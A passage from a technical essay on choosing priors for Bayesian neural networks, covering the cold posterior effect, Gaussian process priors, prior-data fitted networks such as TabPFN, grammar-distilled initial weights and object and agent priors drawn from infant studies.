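On ordinary photographs, the uncooled posterior (T = 1) performed best. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the code from the 2020 experiments and found no cold posterior effect once they turned data augmentation off. They concluded that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

That conclusion does not cover the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues had found the effect without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 was the most accurate of the temperatures they tried on the reviews, but they had changed both the sampler and the variance of the prior (from 1 to 1/40), and either change could explain the different result. The shape of the prior made little difference on this task. Accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution.

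Lucius Bushnaq has objected that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly. Bushnaq holds that Bayesian updating should generalise at least as well as ordinary training, and so distrusts a posterior average that does worse. On this view, networks generalise because simple functions take up far more of weight space than complex ones, and a correct sampler must spend its time in proportion to that volume. Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with R-hat, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each and is close to 1 when the chains agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some individual weights. Bushnaq infers that the chains moved between regions and spent too long in small ones, whose functions generalise badly.

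Parts of this objection are weak. The sampled posterior did worse than ordinary training only on the corrupted photographs, and Bayes' rule promises nothing about data from a different source. A simple mechanism could account for the result there. If a pixel is always black in training, its weights never affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Weight decay would set them to zero, but the sampled networks have random values there, which add noise as soon as damage makes the pixel bright. (In real photographs, certain combinations of neighbouring pixels hardly ever vary, and could have the same effect.)

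A large R-hat for the weights also suggests that the chains stayed in different regions rather than moving between them. This can be harmless, because swapping hidden units gives many settings of the weights that compute the same function, so chains in different regions can still produce the same predictions.

Bushnaq's main point still holds. Three chains can agree with one another and all miss the region that holds most of the probability. Izmailov and colleagues accept that no test can rule this out. Their samples are a far more careful approximation than the earlier ones, but nobody knows how close they are to the true posterior.

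### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments suggest that computation causes more of the problem. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared four families of prior, including the Gaussian and the Cauchy, across seven approximate methods. They used three image datasets without augmentation and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves were nearly the same for all the priors.

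The choice of method mattered much more. The cold posterior effect was strong in mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with an independent bell curve for each weight, and weak in methods that train a group of networks together and push them apart. Cheng and colleagues cite the possible explanation that mean-field approximations can exaggerate the spread of the predictions, which cooling reduces.

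This does not overturn the earlier result on heavy tails. The 2026 experiments kept the scale of each prior fixed and tested only simple families. A crude approximation may also hide differences between priors that a better sampler would reveal, and Fortuin's earlier team had likewise found that priors made little difference under mean-field inference. Augmentation does not fully explain the effect either, since Cheng and colleagues also cite work in which the effect persisted after researchers handled augmentation in a properly Bayesian way.

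The effect has also appeared outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), an agent learned to play simplified Atari games with a Bayesian network that estimated the value of each action. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures, scores were higher at lower temperatures.

Sampling now takes much less computation than it used to. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in *Position* that once a chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that found it. In one comparison they cite, using a network with 11.2 million weights, sampling reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and averaging separately trained networks reached 90%. In another, using a network with 22 million weights, both methods reached 77%, but sampling gave better probabilities. They defend the plain Gaussian prior partly because recent samplers do so well with it. These results are good evidence that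 the Gaussian prior does not prevent strong performance, but the comparisons did not test it against other priors.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, explain why the data may seem to teach a large network almost nothing about its weights. Their simplest example has one input and M linear hidden units:

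f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M) × x

If y is close to x in the data, the sum in brackets must be close to 1. With many units, each product has to contribute only about 1/M on average. The covariance between the two weights of a unit is then about 1/M, or 0.01 for 100 units, and the posterior for each weight is almost the same as its prior. The learner still knows the function almost exactly, because the data constrain the sum of the products.

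Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity and found the same pattern in deeper networks, mostly in the middle layers. They also found that predictions stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains. This is mildly reassuring about Bushnaq's worry, since extra chains should keep improving predictions if the posterior has many important, isolated regions. But predictions would also stop improving if every chain missed the same region.

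### Gelada and Buckman's objection

Gelada and Buckman call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if, among functions that fit the data equally well, it gives similar probabilities to those that generalise and those that do not. They argue that the resulting uncertainty about new inputs is useless. Better sampling cannot solve this problem.

Some functions fit the training set but fail to generalise. We can find one by training a large network on the original training set plus further examples with wrong labels. Large networks can fit all of this data, so the trained network gets every original example right but does terribly on new ones.

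Gelada and Buckman suspect that Gaussian weight priors favor this bad function about as much as a good one. The Gaussian density changes smoothly, and training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting point whether the labels are right or wrong, so the good and bad weights should have similar densities. If so, Bayesian neural networks that work may do so only because their approximations are far from the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman call this part of the argument speculation.

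A function's prior probability depends on the total volume of the weight settings that compute it, as well as on the density at each one, so it can't be inferred from density alone. Suppose the settings for a good function fill a region with 10,000 dimensions, and those for a bad function fill a region that is 1% narrower in every dimension. The density may be practically the same in both, but the second region has only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of the first, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

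The suggestion about approximations also has trouble with the 2021 results. If bad approximations were what made Bayesian networks work, more careful sampling should have made them worse. On ordinary photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got 89.6% right and mean-field inference 86.5%. (On corrupted photographs the order was reversed.)

### Architecture and averaging

The volume argument shows only that a Gaussian weight prior could favour functions that generalise. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the prior does favour such functions in practice, because of the architecture. They concede that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning".

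Some of their evidence comes from untrained networks. They drew random weights for a small convolutional network and compared its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits. The outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits, so the prior already made similar outputs more likely for images of the same digit. They also cite an experiment in which a simple classifier correctly labeled 54% of CIFAR-10 photographs from the raw pixels, and 71% after the photographs passed through an untrained convolutional network.

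These findings are compatible with the random networks' putting nearly every photograph in the same few classes. A network can give all digits a high score for "seven" and still give two threes more similar scores than a three and an eight. The overall tilt towards certain classes is a flaw in the prior, but it may do little harm if a modest number of labels can correct it.

Wilson and Izmailov also answer the argument from wrong labels. They fitted a Gaussian process, whose prior applies directly to functions, to CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. It matched 100% of the training labels but only 10.4% of the test labels, which is about chance. When trained on the true labels, the same model classified 54.3% of the test photographs correctly. A prior can therefore be broad enough to fit random labels and still prefer sensible functions.

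The marginal likelihood tests that preference more directly, since it is the probability that the prior assigns to the labels. Wilson and Izmailov found that it fell steadily as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, both for the Gaussian process and for a Bayesian neural network. We would expect this from a prior that is not generalization-agnostic, although the values for the neural network were rough approximations.

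Their other defence is that the main benefit of Bayesian methods comes from averaging. Wilson argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) that the distinguishing feature of the approach is averaging over weight settings, "not the prior, or Bayes rule". Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, but one gives a new photograph a 99% probability of showing a cat and the other gives it 1%. If the photograph does show a cat, picking one network at random has an expected log loss of 3.3 bits. Averaging their probabilities gives 50%, with a loss of one bit.

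The same reasoning applies to deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting points. Wilson and Izmailov regard ensembles as approximately Bayesian because they average over several good explanations of the data, whereas Gelada and Buckman treat their success as evidence against Bayesian neural networks. The 2021 measurements partly support Wilson and Izmailov. An ensemble of 50 networks gave the same top answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 91.5% of the test photographs, compared with 88.8% for mean-field inference, which people usually call Bayesian. One of the Hamiltonian chains agreed with the other two on 94.0%.

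Averaging cannot make up for a bad prior over functions, though. The learner that gives all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions equal probability averages over them perfectly and still predicts no better than a coin flip. Averaging helps real networks because their architectures, which people chose using what they knew about the problem, already favour functions worth averaging. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position because its designers expected a cat to look much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right. The case for keeping vague weight priors is therefore strongest where somebody has found an architecture that suits the problem.

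## Stating the prior over functions or over sampled datasets

An engineer who knows that electricity demand roughly repeats every 24 hours has no good way to express this as a prior over a network's weights. The engineer can express it in at least two other ways: by writing down a probability distribution over demand curves, or by writing a program that generates imaginary demand records and training a network to predict the missing parts.

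### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes, which also arise as the limit of very wide networks, are the usual way to state beliefs about functions directly. The modeller specifies a mean for each input, often zero, and the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A popular choice is the radial basis function kernel:

k(x, x′) = α² × exp(−(x − x′)²/l²)

The amplitude α sets how far the function typically differs from its mean, and the lengthscale l sets how fast it can change. If x is the time of day and l is 2 hours, temperatures half an hour apart have a correlation of 0.94, and those six hours apart have a correlation of 0.0001.

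The engineer's belief about electricity takes one more factor:

k(x, x′) = α² × exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/24)) × exp(−(x − x′)²/720²)

The sine is zero whenever the two times are a whole number of days apart, and the last factor lets the daily pattern drift over a month or so. Current demand has a correlation of 0.999 with demand at the same time tomorrow, 0.95 with demand at the same time next week, and 0.14 with demand in twelve hours. If the meter has a random error with standard deviation s, the modeller adds s² to the variance of each reading. An engineer can look up or dispute each of these numbers.

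The computation needed for exact prediction grows with the cube of the number of observations. A fixed kernel also prevents the model from learning new features, as in infinitely wide networks. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep the neural network and borrow only the prior.

### Fitting a weight prior to a Gaussian process

In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) adjusted a prior over weights until random networks drawn from it behaved like random functions from a chosen Gaussian process. In the simplest version, each layer has one adjustable variance for its weights and another for its biases. A hierarchical version puts a distribution over each variance.

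The fit requires a measure of the distance between two distributions over functions. Tran and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves centred on zero with standard deviations 1 and 2, it is 0.80.

No such formula exists for functions drawn from a network, so the method estimates the distance from samples. It picks a set of inputs (100 in the regression experiments) and evaluates 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 from the network at those inputs. A second network scores each function, and two functions' scores cannot differ by more than the distance between the functions. This network is trained to make the gap between the two groups' average scores as large as possible, and the resulting gap estimates the Wasserstein distance. The method then changes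 the variances slightly to shrink the gap, retrains the scoring network, and repeats. Earlier work used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, but in Tran and colleagues' comparison those fits improved for a few steps and then got worse.

The fit largely removed one flaw of the standard Gaussian prior. In a small convolutional network, each random draw from the standard prior assigned nearly all of a set of handwritten digits to a single class, much as Wenzel and colleagues had found with photographs. Draws from the fitted prior each spread the digits fairly evenly over the ten classes.

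The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test photographs that three convolutional networks classified correctly, without data augmentation.

| Method | LeNet5 | VGG16 | PreResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian prior | 74.7 | 81.5 | 85.3 |
| Standard Gaussian prior, cold posterior | 74.1 | 82.3 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian prior fitted to a Gaussian process | 75.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 |
| Hierarchical prior, not fitted | 75.2 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
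| Hierarchical prior, fitted | 76.5 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Average of five ordinary networks | 71.1 | 82.0 | 87.8 |

Fitting helped in every case, but often by less than the paper's title suggests. In VGG16, letting the variances differ between layers gained 4.6 percentage points before any fitting, and fitting added one more. In PreResNet20, the fitted Gaussian prior still did worse than cooling the posterior of the standard prior. The fitted hierarchical prior beat the average of ordinary networks at every level of image corruption. This is encouraging because Izmailov and colleagues' carefully sampled posterior had done badly on corrupted photographs.

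The target process for the photographs used a radial basis function kernel on raw pixels. Hardly anyone believes that pixel similarity is a good measure of whether two pictures show the same animal, and Tran and colleagues call the choice of a Gaussian process "essentially heuristic". The fit probably transfers a reasonable scale and smoothness. It adjusts only a few numbers in each layer, so the convolutional architecture still determines most of the prior.

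### Stating how much the inputs can explain

Scientists often know roughly how predictable something is even if they know little about the shape of the function. A single gene may explain only 1% of the variation in people's height. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, turned this sort of knowledge into a weight prior. They start from the proportion of variance explained, which is

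variance of f(x) / (variance of f(x) + variance of the noise)

If the noise variance is 1, a function needs a variance of about 0.01 to explain 1% of the variance in the data, and a variance of 4 to explain 80%. The second function needs output weights about 20 times larger. Cui and colleagues draw networks from the prior, calculate the proportion of variance each one explains, and adjust the weight scales until the distribution of these proportions matches the one the scientist specified.

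They also let the scientist state how many inputs matter. A common prior includes each input independently with a fixed probability. With 100 inputs and a probability of 0.05, there is about a 98% chance that between 1 and 10 inputs are relevant, so this prior cannot express the belief that every number from 5 to 50 is equally likely. Cui and colleagues' prior first draws the number of relevant inputs from any distribution the scientist chooses, then draws which inputs those are. Evidence for some inputs can therefore count against others. If a scientist is certain that exactly five matter, good evidence for five of them rules out the other 95, whereas independent inclusion would leave each of those at 5%. The new prior improved predictions on several public datasets and in a genetics application, and often did better than choosing the scales by repeated testing on held-out data.

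### Why objects do not fit into a kernel

Priors of this kind can encode smoothness, periods, amplitudes, noise levels and the number of relevant inputs, but they are poorly suited to encoding the belief that there are objects. Suppose the function gives the brightness of each pixel at each moment in a video of two rolling balls. Whether two pixels at different times have similar brightness depends on whether they show the same ball, which depends on the balls' positions in that particular video. The kernel has to assign the pair a single covariance in advance. Averaged over all the places the balls could be, that covariance captures little more than the tendency of pixels close together in space and time to look alike. The distribution also isn't Gaussian, since a pixel near the edge of a ball is usually bright or dark and seldom in between.

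A modeller could define a separate kernel for every arrangement of the balls and put a prior over the arrangements. But then the belief about objects would be in the prior over arrangements, and the kernels would add only details.

It is much easier to write a program that draws a number of balls, gives each a size, a position and a velocity, moves them, and colours the pixels they cover. The program defines a prior over videos, even if its author does not know how to calculate the probability of any particular video. The difficulty is then getting a posterior from it.

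### Training a network on samples from the prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced a method that needs only a program that can draw a hypothesis from the prior and use it to generate a dataset. For each generated dataset, the method hides one label, has a network predict a probability distribution over that label from the rest of the dataset, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss. After training, the network takes a real dataset as input and makes its predictions in one pass, without changing its weights. Müller and colleagues call this a prior-data fitted network.

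A box of coins shows why this approximates Bayesian inference. Half the coins are fair and half have two heads. The program picks a coin and tosses it three times. In 800 typical runs, all 400 of the two-headed coins and 100 of the 400 fair ones start with two heads. Of these 500 runs, 450 continue with a third head. A network predicting the third toss after two heads therefore minimizes its log loss by giving heads a probability of 0.9, and nobody has to calculate a likelihood or a posterior to train it. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the posterior probability of a two-headed coin is 0.8, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

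In general, if p is the exact Bayesian prediction and q is the network's, then

expected loss of q = expected loss of p + average of KL(p‖q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. In the coin example, answering 0.8 instead of 0.9 adds 0.053 bits to the loss. The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can reduce the loss only by bringing q closer to p.

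Müller and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is available. In their plots, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the true ones. The match improved as they trained on more datasets, and it remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. For a Gaussian process with unknown lengthscale and amplitude, which has no exact solution, the network came closer to the right predictions than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster. With small Bayesian neural networks, it was as accurate as a good sampler and about 10,000 times faster.

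They then built a prior that draws the network's architecture at random as well as its weights. This only partly answers Garriga-Alonso's complaint that any particular width and depth would be arbitrary, because they chose the distribution over architectures using six other real datasets. On about 20 real tables with only 30 labelled rows each, the predictions ranked better on average than those of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and took 13 seconds instead of about 20 hours.

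Müller and colleagues wrote a prior for handwriting in 55 lines of code. The code generates a character by drawing a few random straight lines, then makes further examples of it by moving the lines slightly. After further training on real alphabets, the network did about as well as the best existing methods at recognising new characters from five examples each. The belief that characters consist of strokes is easy to program but would be awkward to express as a kernel on pixels.

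### Random causal models as a prior for tables

The best-known network of this type is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) based its prior on structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus random noise, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

To generate a table, the program draws a random causal graph, favoring graphs with few variables, and a random function for each variable. It then feeds noise through the graph once for every row. Some of the variables become columns and another becomes the target, while the rest stay hidden. The target can be a cause or an effect of the other columns. Half the training tables came from this procedure and half from random neural networks. Hollmann and colleagues trained a single network on about 9 million tables, which took 20 hours on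 eight graphics cards.

The researchers tested TabPFN on 18 real datasets with up to 1,000 training rows and no missing values. It needed less than a second for each dataset and did about as well as the best automated systems did with an hour of tuning. It was weaker on tables with missing values or with categories instead of numbers. The generator made some allowance for both, but the researchers had designed it mainly for purely numerical tables.

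The next version supports both categories and missing values. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained the model on around 100 million tables, generated by feeding noise through causal graphs. The links in these graphs include small neural networks, decision trees and steps that turn numbers into categories. The researchers also left out values in varying patterns. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, the model did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

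Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, describes the current version in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). This version handles a million rows and ranks first on several public benchmarks. Heavily tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, although the gap has narrowed. Prior Labs changed the generator again to produce more very wide tables, more columns with many categories, and more cases where the test rows come from a different group than the training rows, such as a new hospital. The company also roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and changed how the network reads each cell, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the prior.

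This history looks a lot like the cycle of checking and correcting that Neal recommends. The corrections are in terms people can understand, such as "the test rows may come from a new hospital". But the prior can become unreadable again. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant trained on synthetic tables and then on real ones. Part of its prior is whatever the real tables have in common, which nobody has written down.

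### Where the network departs from its prior

Good results on real tables do not show that a network follows its stated prior, because they test the prior and the approximation together. An error in the approximation can even offset an error in the prior. Suppose a coin from outside the box lands heads in 90 of 100 tosses. A single tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. A fair coin would produce 90 heads in 100 tosses less than once in 10¹⁶ runs, so the training data will not include such a case and the loss does not determine what the network predicts for it. The network might well predict 0.9, which would be unfaithful to the prior but much closer to the truth.

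TabPFN provides some direct evidence that a trained network can depart from the exact Bayesian prediction. Hollmann and colleagues shuffled the order of columns and class labels during training, so the order carries no information under the prior, and an exact Bayesian prediction would ignore it. Yet when they averaged the first TabPFN's predictions over 32 rearranged copies of the table, its average rank among the methods they tested improved from 3.8 to 2.9. Some of the gain may have come from a transformation also applied to the numbers in about half of the copies, but if the order made no difference, there would be little reason to rearrange the columns. TabPFN-3.5 still averages over eight rearrangements.

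Other evidence suggests that the causal structure of the prior does affect the trained model. Hollmann and colleagues found that the first TabPFN's predictions favour simple causal explanations, unlike those of the tree-based methods. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a small additional model to read causal graphs from TabPFN's internal activity. This model recovered the graphs better than traditional causal discovery algorithms, particularly from the middle layers, although TabPFN was trained only to predict a column and never had to output a graph. However, TabPFN may not use this causal information for its predictions, even though another model can extract it.

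### Distilling a grammar into starting weights

Prior-data fitted networks keep their weights fixed when they get a new dataset. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) instead put the prior into a network's initial weights and then train it in the ordinary way.

Their prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. A small grammar builds the rules from operations such as "followed by", "or" and "one or more copies of", and gives higher probability to rules with fewer operations. In one such language, each string is an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B. McCoy and Griffiths sampled a language, trained a copy of their network on some of its strings, and measured the copy's errors on others. They then changed the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn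 that language better. They did this 25,000 times.

The test used 56 languages that they had kept out of this process. The network learned them from about as few examples as a Bayesian learner that searches through explicit rules, whereas the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes. This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, which would have been too much for the Bayesian learner. After this training, it handled recursion better than a standard network did.

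*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior at all. Well and colleagues point out that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, but the method only provides a good starting point. More computation should not make a Bayesian learner worse. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data, and when Well and colleagues continued to about 50, the network's loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

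In their second test, Well and colleagues used a language whose strings consist of n As followed by n Bs. The original measure of success covered only the 25 most frequent strings, so they checked every n up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n with the right ending | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 0.327 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 | 0.291 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 0.306 |
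| 10,000 | 25 | 42 | 0.296 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 0.295 |

A learner that has found the true rule gets every n right and has a loss of 0.273. The network did not find it, and 10,000 times as much data did not help it count any further. But in the first row, the network could count to 51 after seeing ten strings with n no larger than 4, so it had not just memorised its examples. The starting weights seem to contain a rough ability to count, as one would want from this prior, but not the exact rule.

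The failures at large n have hardly any effect on log loss, because strings with n above 45 turn up only about once in 80 million in this language. But even with 100,000 examples, the network's loss was 8% above the minimum, and nearly all of that excess must come from slightly wrong probabilities for common strings. Well and colleagues are right that the network only loosely approximates the Bayesian learner. The tenfold saving in data is still real, as long as training stops early.

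### Training first on cellular automata

The grammar prior came from the study of language, but Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried a prior with no linguistic content in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to the states of their neighbours. Their grids had 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights supplied the rule for these changes. Each sequence had a different rule, so a model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps to predict how the grid would continue.

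In one sense this is another weight prior, since random weights define the rules, but Lee and colleagues controlled it by filtering its output. They compressed each sequence with gzip and usually kept only those that stayed above half their original size, which removed the most repetitive patterns.

They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these sequences, where each token stands for a block of four cells, and then on ordinary text. The initial training reduced the final perplexity on web text by 5.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token, so this saves about 0.09 bits per token. Models also reached a given performance with up to 1.6 times less data. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. Most surprisingly, the automata helped more than initial training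 on 1.6 billion tokens of real text, almost ten times as much.

The benefit was mostly in the attention layers, which control how a model combines information from different positions. Resetting those layers before training on text removed more of the gain than resetting any others. Attention heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token were 22 times as common after the automata phase as in untrained models. Such heads help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same input, whether in a grid or a sentence.

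Of the methods here, this one has the weakest connection between the stated prior and the final predictions. Lee and colleagues measured how much the automata helped with text, but not how close the models came to exact Bayesian predictions about the automata. Training on text then changed all the weights. On web text, the models did better if the researchers reset the layers between the attention layers, so some of what those layers had learned was a hindrance. Automaton sequences that gzip could not reduce below half their size helped most with web text, while sequences that shrank to between 30% and 40% of their size helped most with computer code, which gzip compresses by about as much. A prior without words or grammar can therefore help with language, but its designers got the best results by matching it to the data they expected.

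## Priors on objects and agents

A program that draws a few balls and moves them across a screen defines a prior over videos. The programmer has to decide how many balls there may be, how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and whether some of them pursue goals. Researchers who write such programs have based many of these decisions on studies of infants.

### Core knowledge in infants

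Psychologists infer what infants expect from how long they look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at events they did not expect. In a 1995 experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, four-month-olds watched something pass behind one screen and come out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Afterwards they looked longer at a single object than at a pair, which suggests they expected two objects, since one could not have reached the second screen without crossing the gap. Spelke concluded from many such studies that infants expect objects to hold together, to follow unbroken paths, and to affect each other only by touching.

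Infants also seem to expect an agent to keep the same goal, rather than repeat the same movement. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), a review of common sense in AI, describes the finding that infants look longer when an agent switches to a different object, even if it takes the same route.

Spelke and Katherine Kinzler called these early abilities core knowledge. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), they described four systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social life. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues drew on this research to argue that a machine should have an early grasp of physics and psychology, as children do, and use it to build causal models of what it encounters. They took no position on whether evolution supplies this knowledge or infants acquire it. The looking-time experiments alone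 do not settle that question, since a four-month-old has already had roughly a thousand waking hours in which to learn.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) used core knowledge to specify a set of video games for testing AI. The paper describes objects as coherent, persistent entities that can move, collide or pass behind one another, and agents as objects that act with intent and pursue goals. These descriptions are enough for designing games, but a Bayesian learner also needs probabilities.

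### A prior on objects

The table shows one way to turn the assumptions about objects into a program that generates videos. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Instruction in the program |
|---|---|
| Number | Keep adding objects with probability 0.8 each time, which gives four on average |
| Cohesion | Give each object one position and one velocity, which all its pixels share |
| Persistence | Let each object vanish with probability 0.01 per frame |
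| Motion | Keep the last velocity, with a small random change |
| Contact | Let one object affect another only when they touch, by a rule that depends on their types |

Assuming that objects are cohesive can greatly reduce log loss. Suppose a red square of 10 × 10 pixels moves one step left, right, up or down. A learner that predicts each pixel's direction independently gives this movement a probability of 4⁻¹⁰⁰, a loss of 200 bits. If the learner assumes the square can only move as a whole, the loss is two bits. This comparison exaggerates the object prior's advantage, because hardly anyone would use the pixel-by-pixel alternative. A prior that only expects neighbouring pixels to change together would have a loss somewhere in between.

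Persistence matters most when an object is out of sight. If a ball rolls behind a screen for 10 frames, the probability that it still exists is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and its last velocity predicts roughly where it should come out. A learner that predicts each frame only from the previous one has no information about the ball once it is hidden.

The contact rule limits the number of possible causes. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, and without the rule any of them might explain why a ball has just changed course. With the rule, the learner only has to consider the objects the ball touched.

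### A prior on agents

An agent, for this purpose, has a goal and tends to choose actions that serve it. Given the goal, a planner can work out which actions those are. Inferring the goal from the actions is the reverse problem, which researchers call inverse planning:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here g is the goal, aᵢ is the action at step i, and sᵢ is the situation in which the agent took it. The formula is Bayes' rule with goals as the hypotheses. Its likelihood needs a theory of how agents choose, and a common one, which *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses, is

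P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is minus the cost of reaching the goal from s when the agent starts with action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more reliably. The prior over goals can also be informative. For example, *NIPE* gives higher probability to lower-cost goals.

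Suppose a dot on a grid has a goal some distance straight ahead, and each step costs 1. A step in any other direction adds 2 to the total cost, because the dot has to undo it. With β = 1.42, the dot steps towards its goal with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.05. A passive dot moves in each direction with probability 0.25.

A learner gives the dot a 10% prior probability of being an agent, then sees it take five steps in the same direction. If the learner already knows that an agent's goal would lie that way, the likelihoods are 0.85⁵ = 0.444 for an agent and 0.25⁵ = 0.00098 for a passive dot, a ratio of about 454. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 50 to 1, or a 98% probability that the dot is an agent.

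If the goal is equally likely to lie in any of the four directions, the likelihood for an agent is the average over them, 0.25 × 0.85⁵ + 0.75 × 0.05⁵ = 0.111. The posterior probability of an agent is 93%.

| Steps in the same direction | Agent, goal known | Agent, goal one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% |
| 3 | 81% | 52% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 93% |

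The first step doesn't help the learner tell an agent from a passive dot, because an agent whose goal is unknown is as likely as a passive dot to set off in any given direction. Later steps are evidence of an agent when they continue in the same direction as the first. After five steps in one direction, the learner gives a probability of 0.81 to a sixth step the same way. If that step occurs, the learner's log loss is 0.31 bits, compared with two bits for a learner that considers only random drift.

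The result depends heavily on how passive objects are modelled. Suppose a passive dot can roll, starting in a random direction and continuing the same way with probability 0.85. The likelihood of five steps in a line is then 0.25 × 0.85⁴ = 0.131, slightly higher than for an agent with an unknown goal, so a straight path across an empty field cannot distinguish a rolling object from an agent. The probability that the dot is an agent falls to 8.6%.

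In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. They seem to have expected it to take the efficient route, even though they had seen it jump before.

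### EMPA

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, a complete game-playing system built on these ideas. EMPA learns the rules of simple two-dimensional games by playing them. Its input is a list of the objects on the board, their classes and positions, and what happened when two of them touched, so it doesn't have to find the objects in an image. The walls and the object the player controls are also identified for it from the start.

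Each of EMPA's hypotheses is a complete rulebook for the game, with three parts:

- For each class of object, whether it stays still, flies in a straight line, wanders at random, or chases or avoids something.
- For each pair of classes, what happens when they touch. One may push, destroy or pick up the other, for example, and the rule can depend on what the player is carrying.
- The conditions for winning and losing, such as having no diamonds left on the board.

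With ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ rulebooks, and EMPA gives each the same prior probability, about 2⁻¹²⁵. A flat prior was useless for the 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no functions because the answer for one input carried no information about any other. EMPA can learn with a flat prior because the assumptions that make learning possible are in its choice of hypothesis class. In its rulebooks, a single collision between a red and a blue object determines what will happen whenever red meets blue.

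EMPA infers the three parts in separate steps. It tracks the probability of every possible type of movement for each class. If an object moves one square to the right three times in a row, each move had a probability of 1 if the object flies to the right and one fifth if it wanders at random, so the evidence favours flying by 125 to 1. For collisions, EMPA keeps only the most probable rule. It keeps all the winning conditions that still fit, and the planner tries to satisfy them together.

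Because a single collision reveals so much, EMPA also plans routes just to bring together objects from two classes it has not yet seen touch. To win, it searches through moves simulated under the most probable rulebook, giving extra credit for partial progress (such as one fewer diamond) and for getting closer to a useful object.

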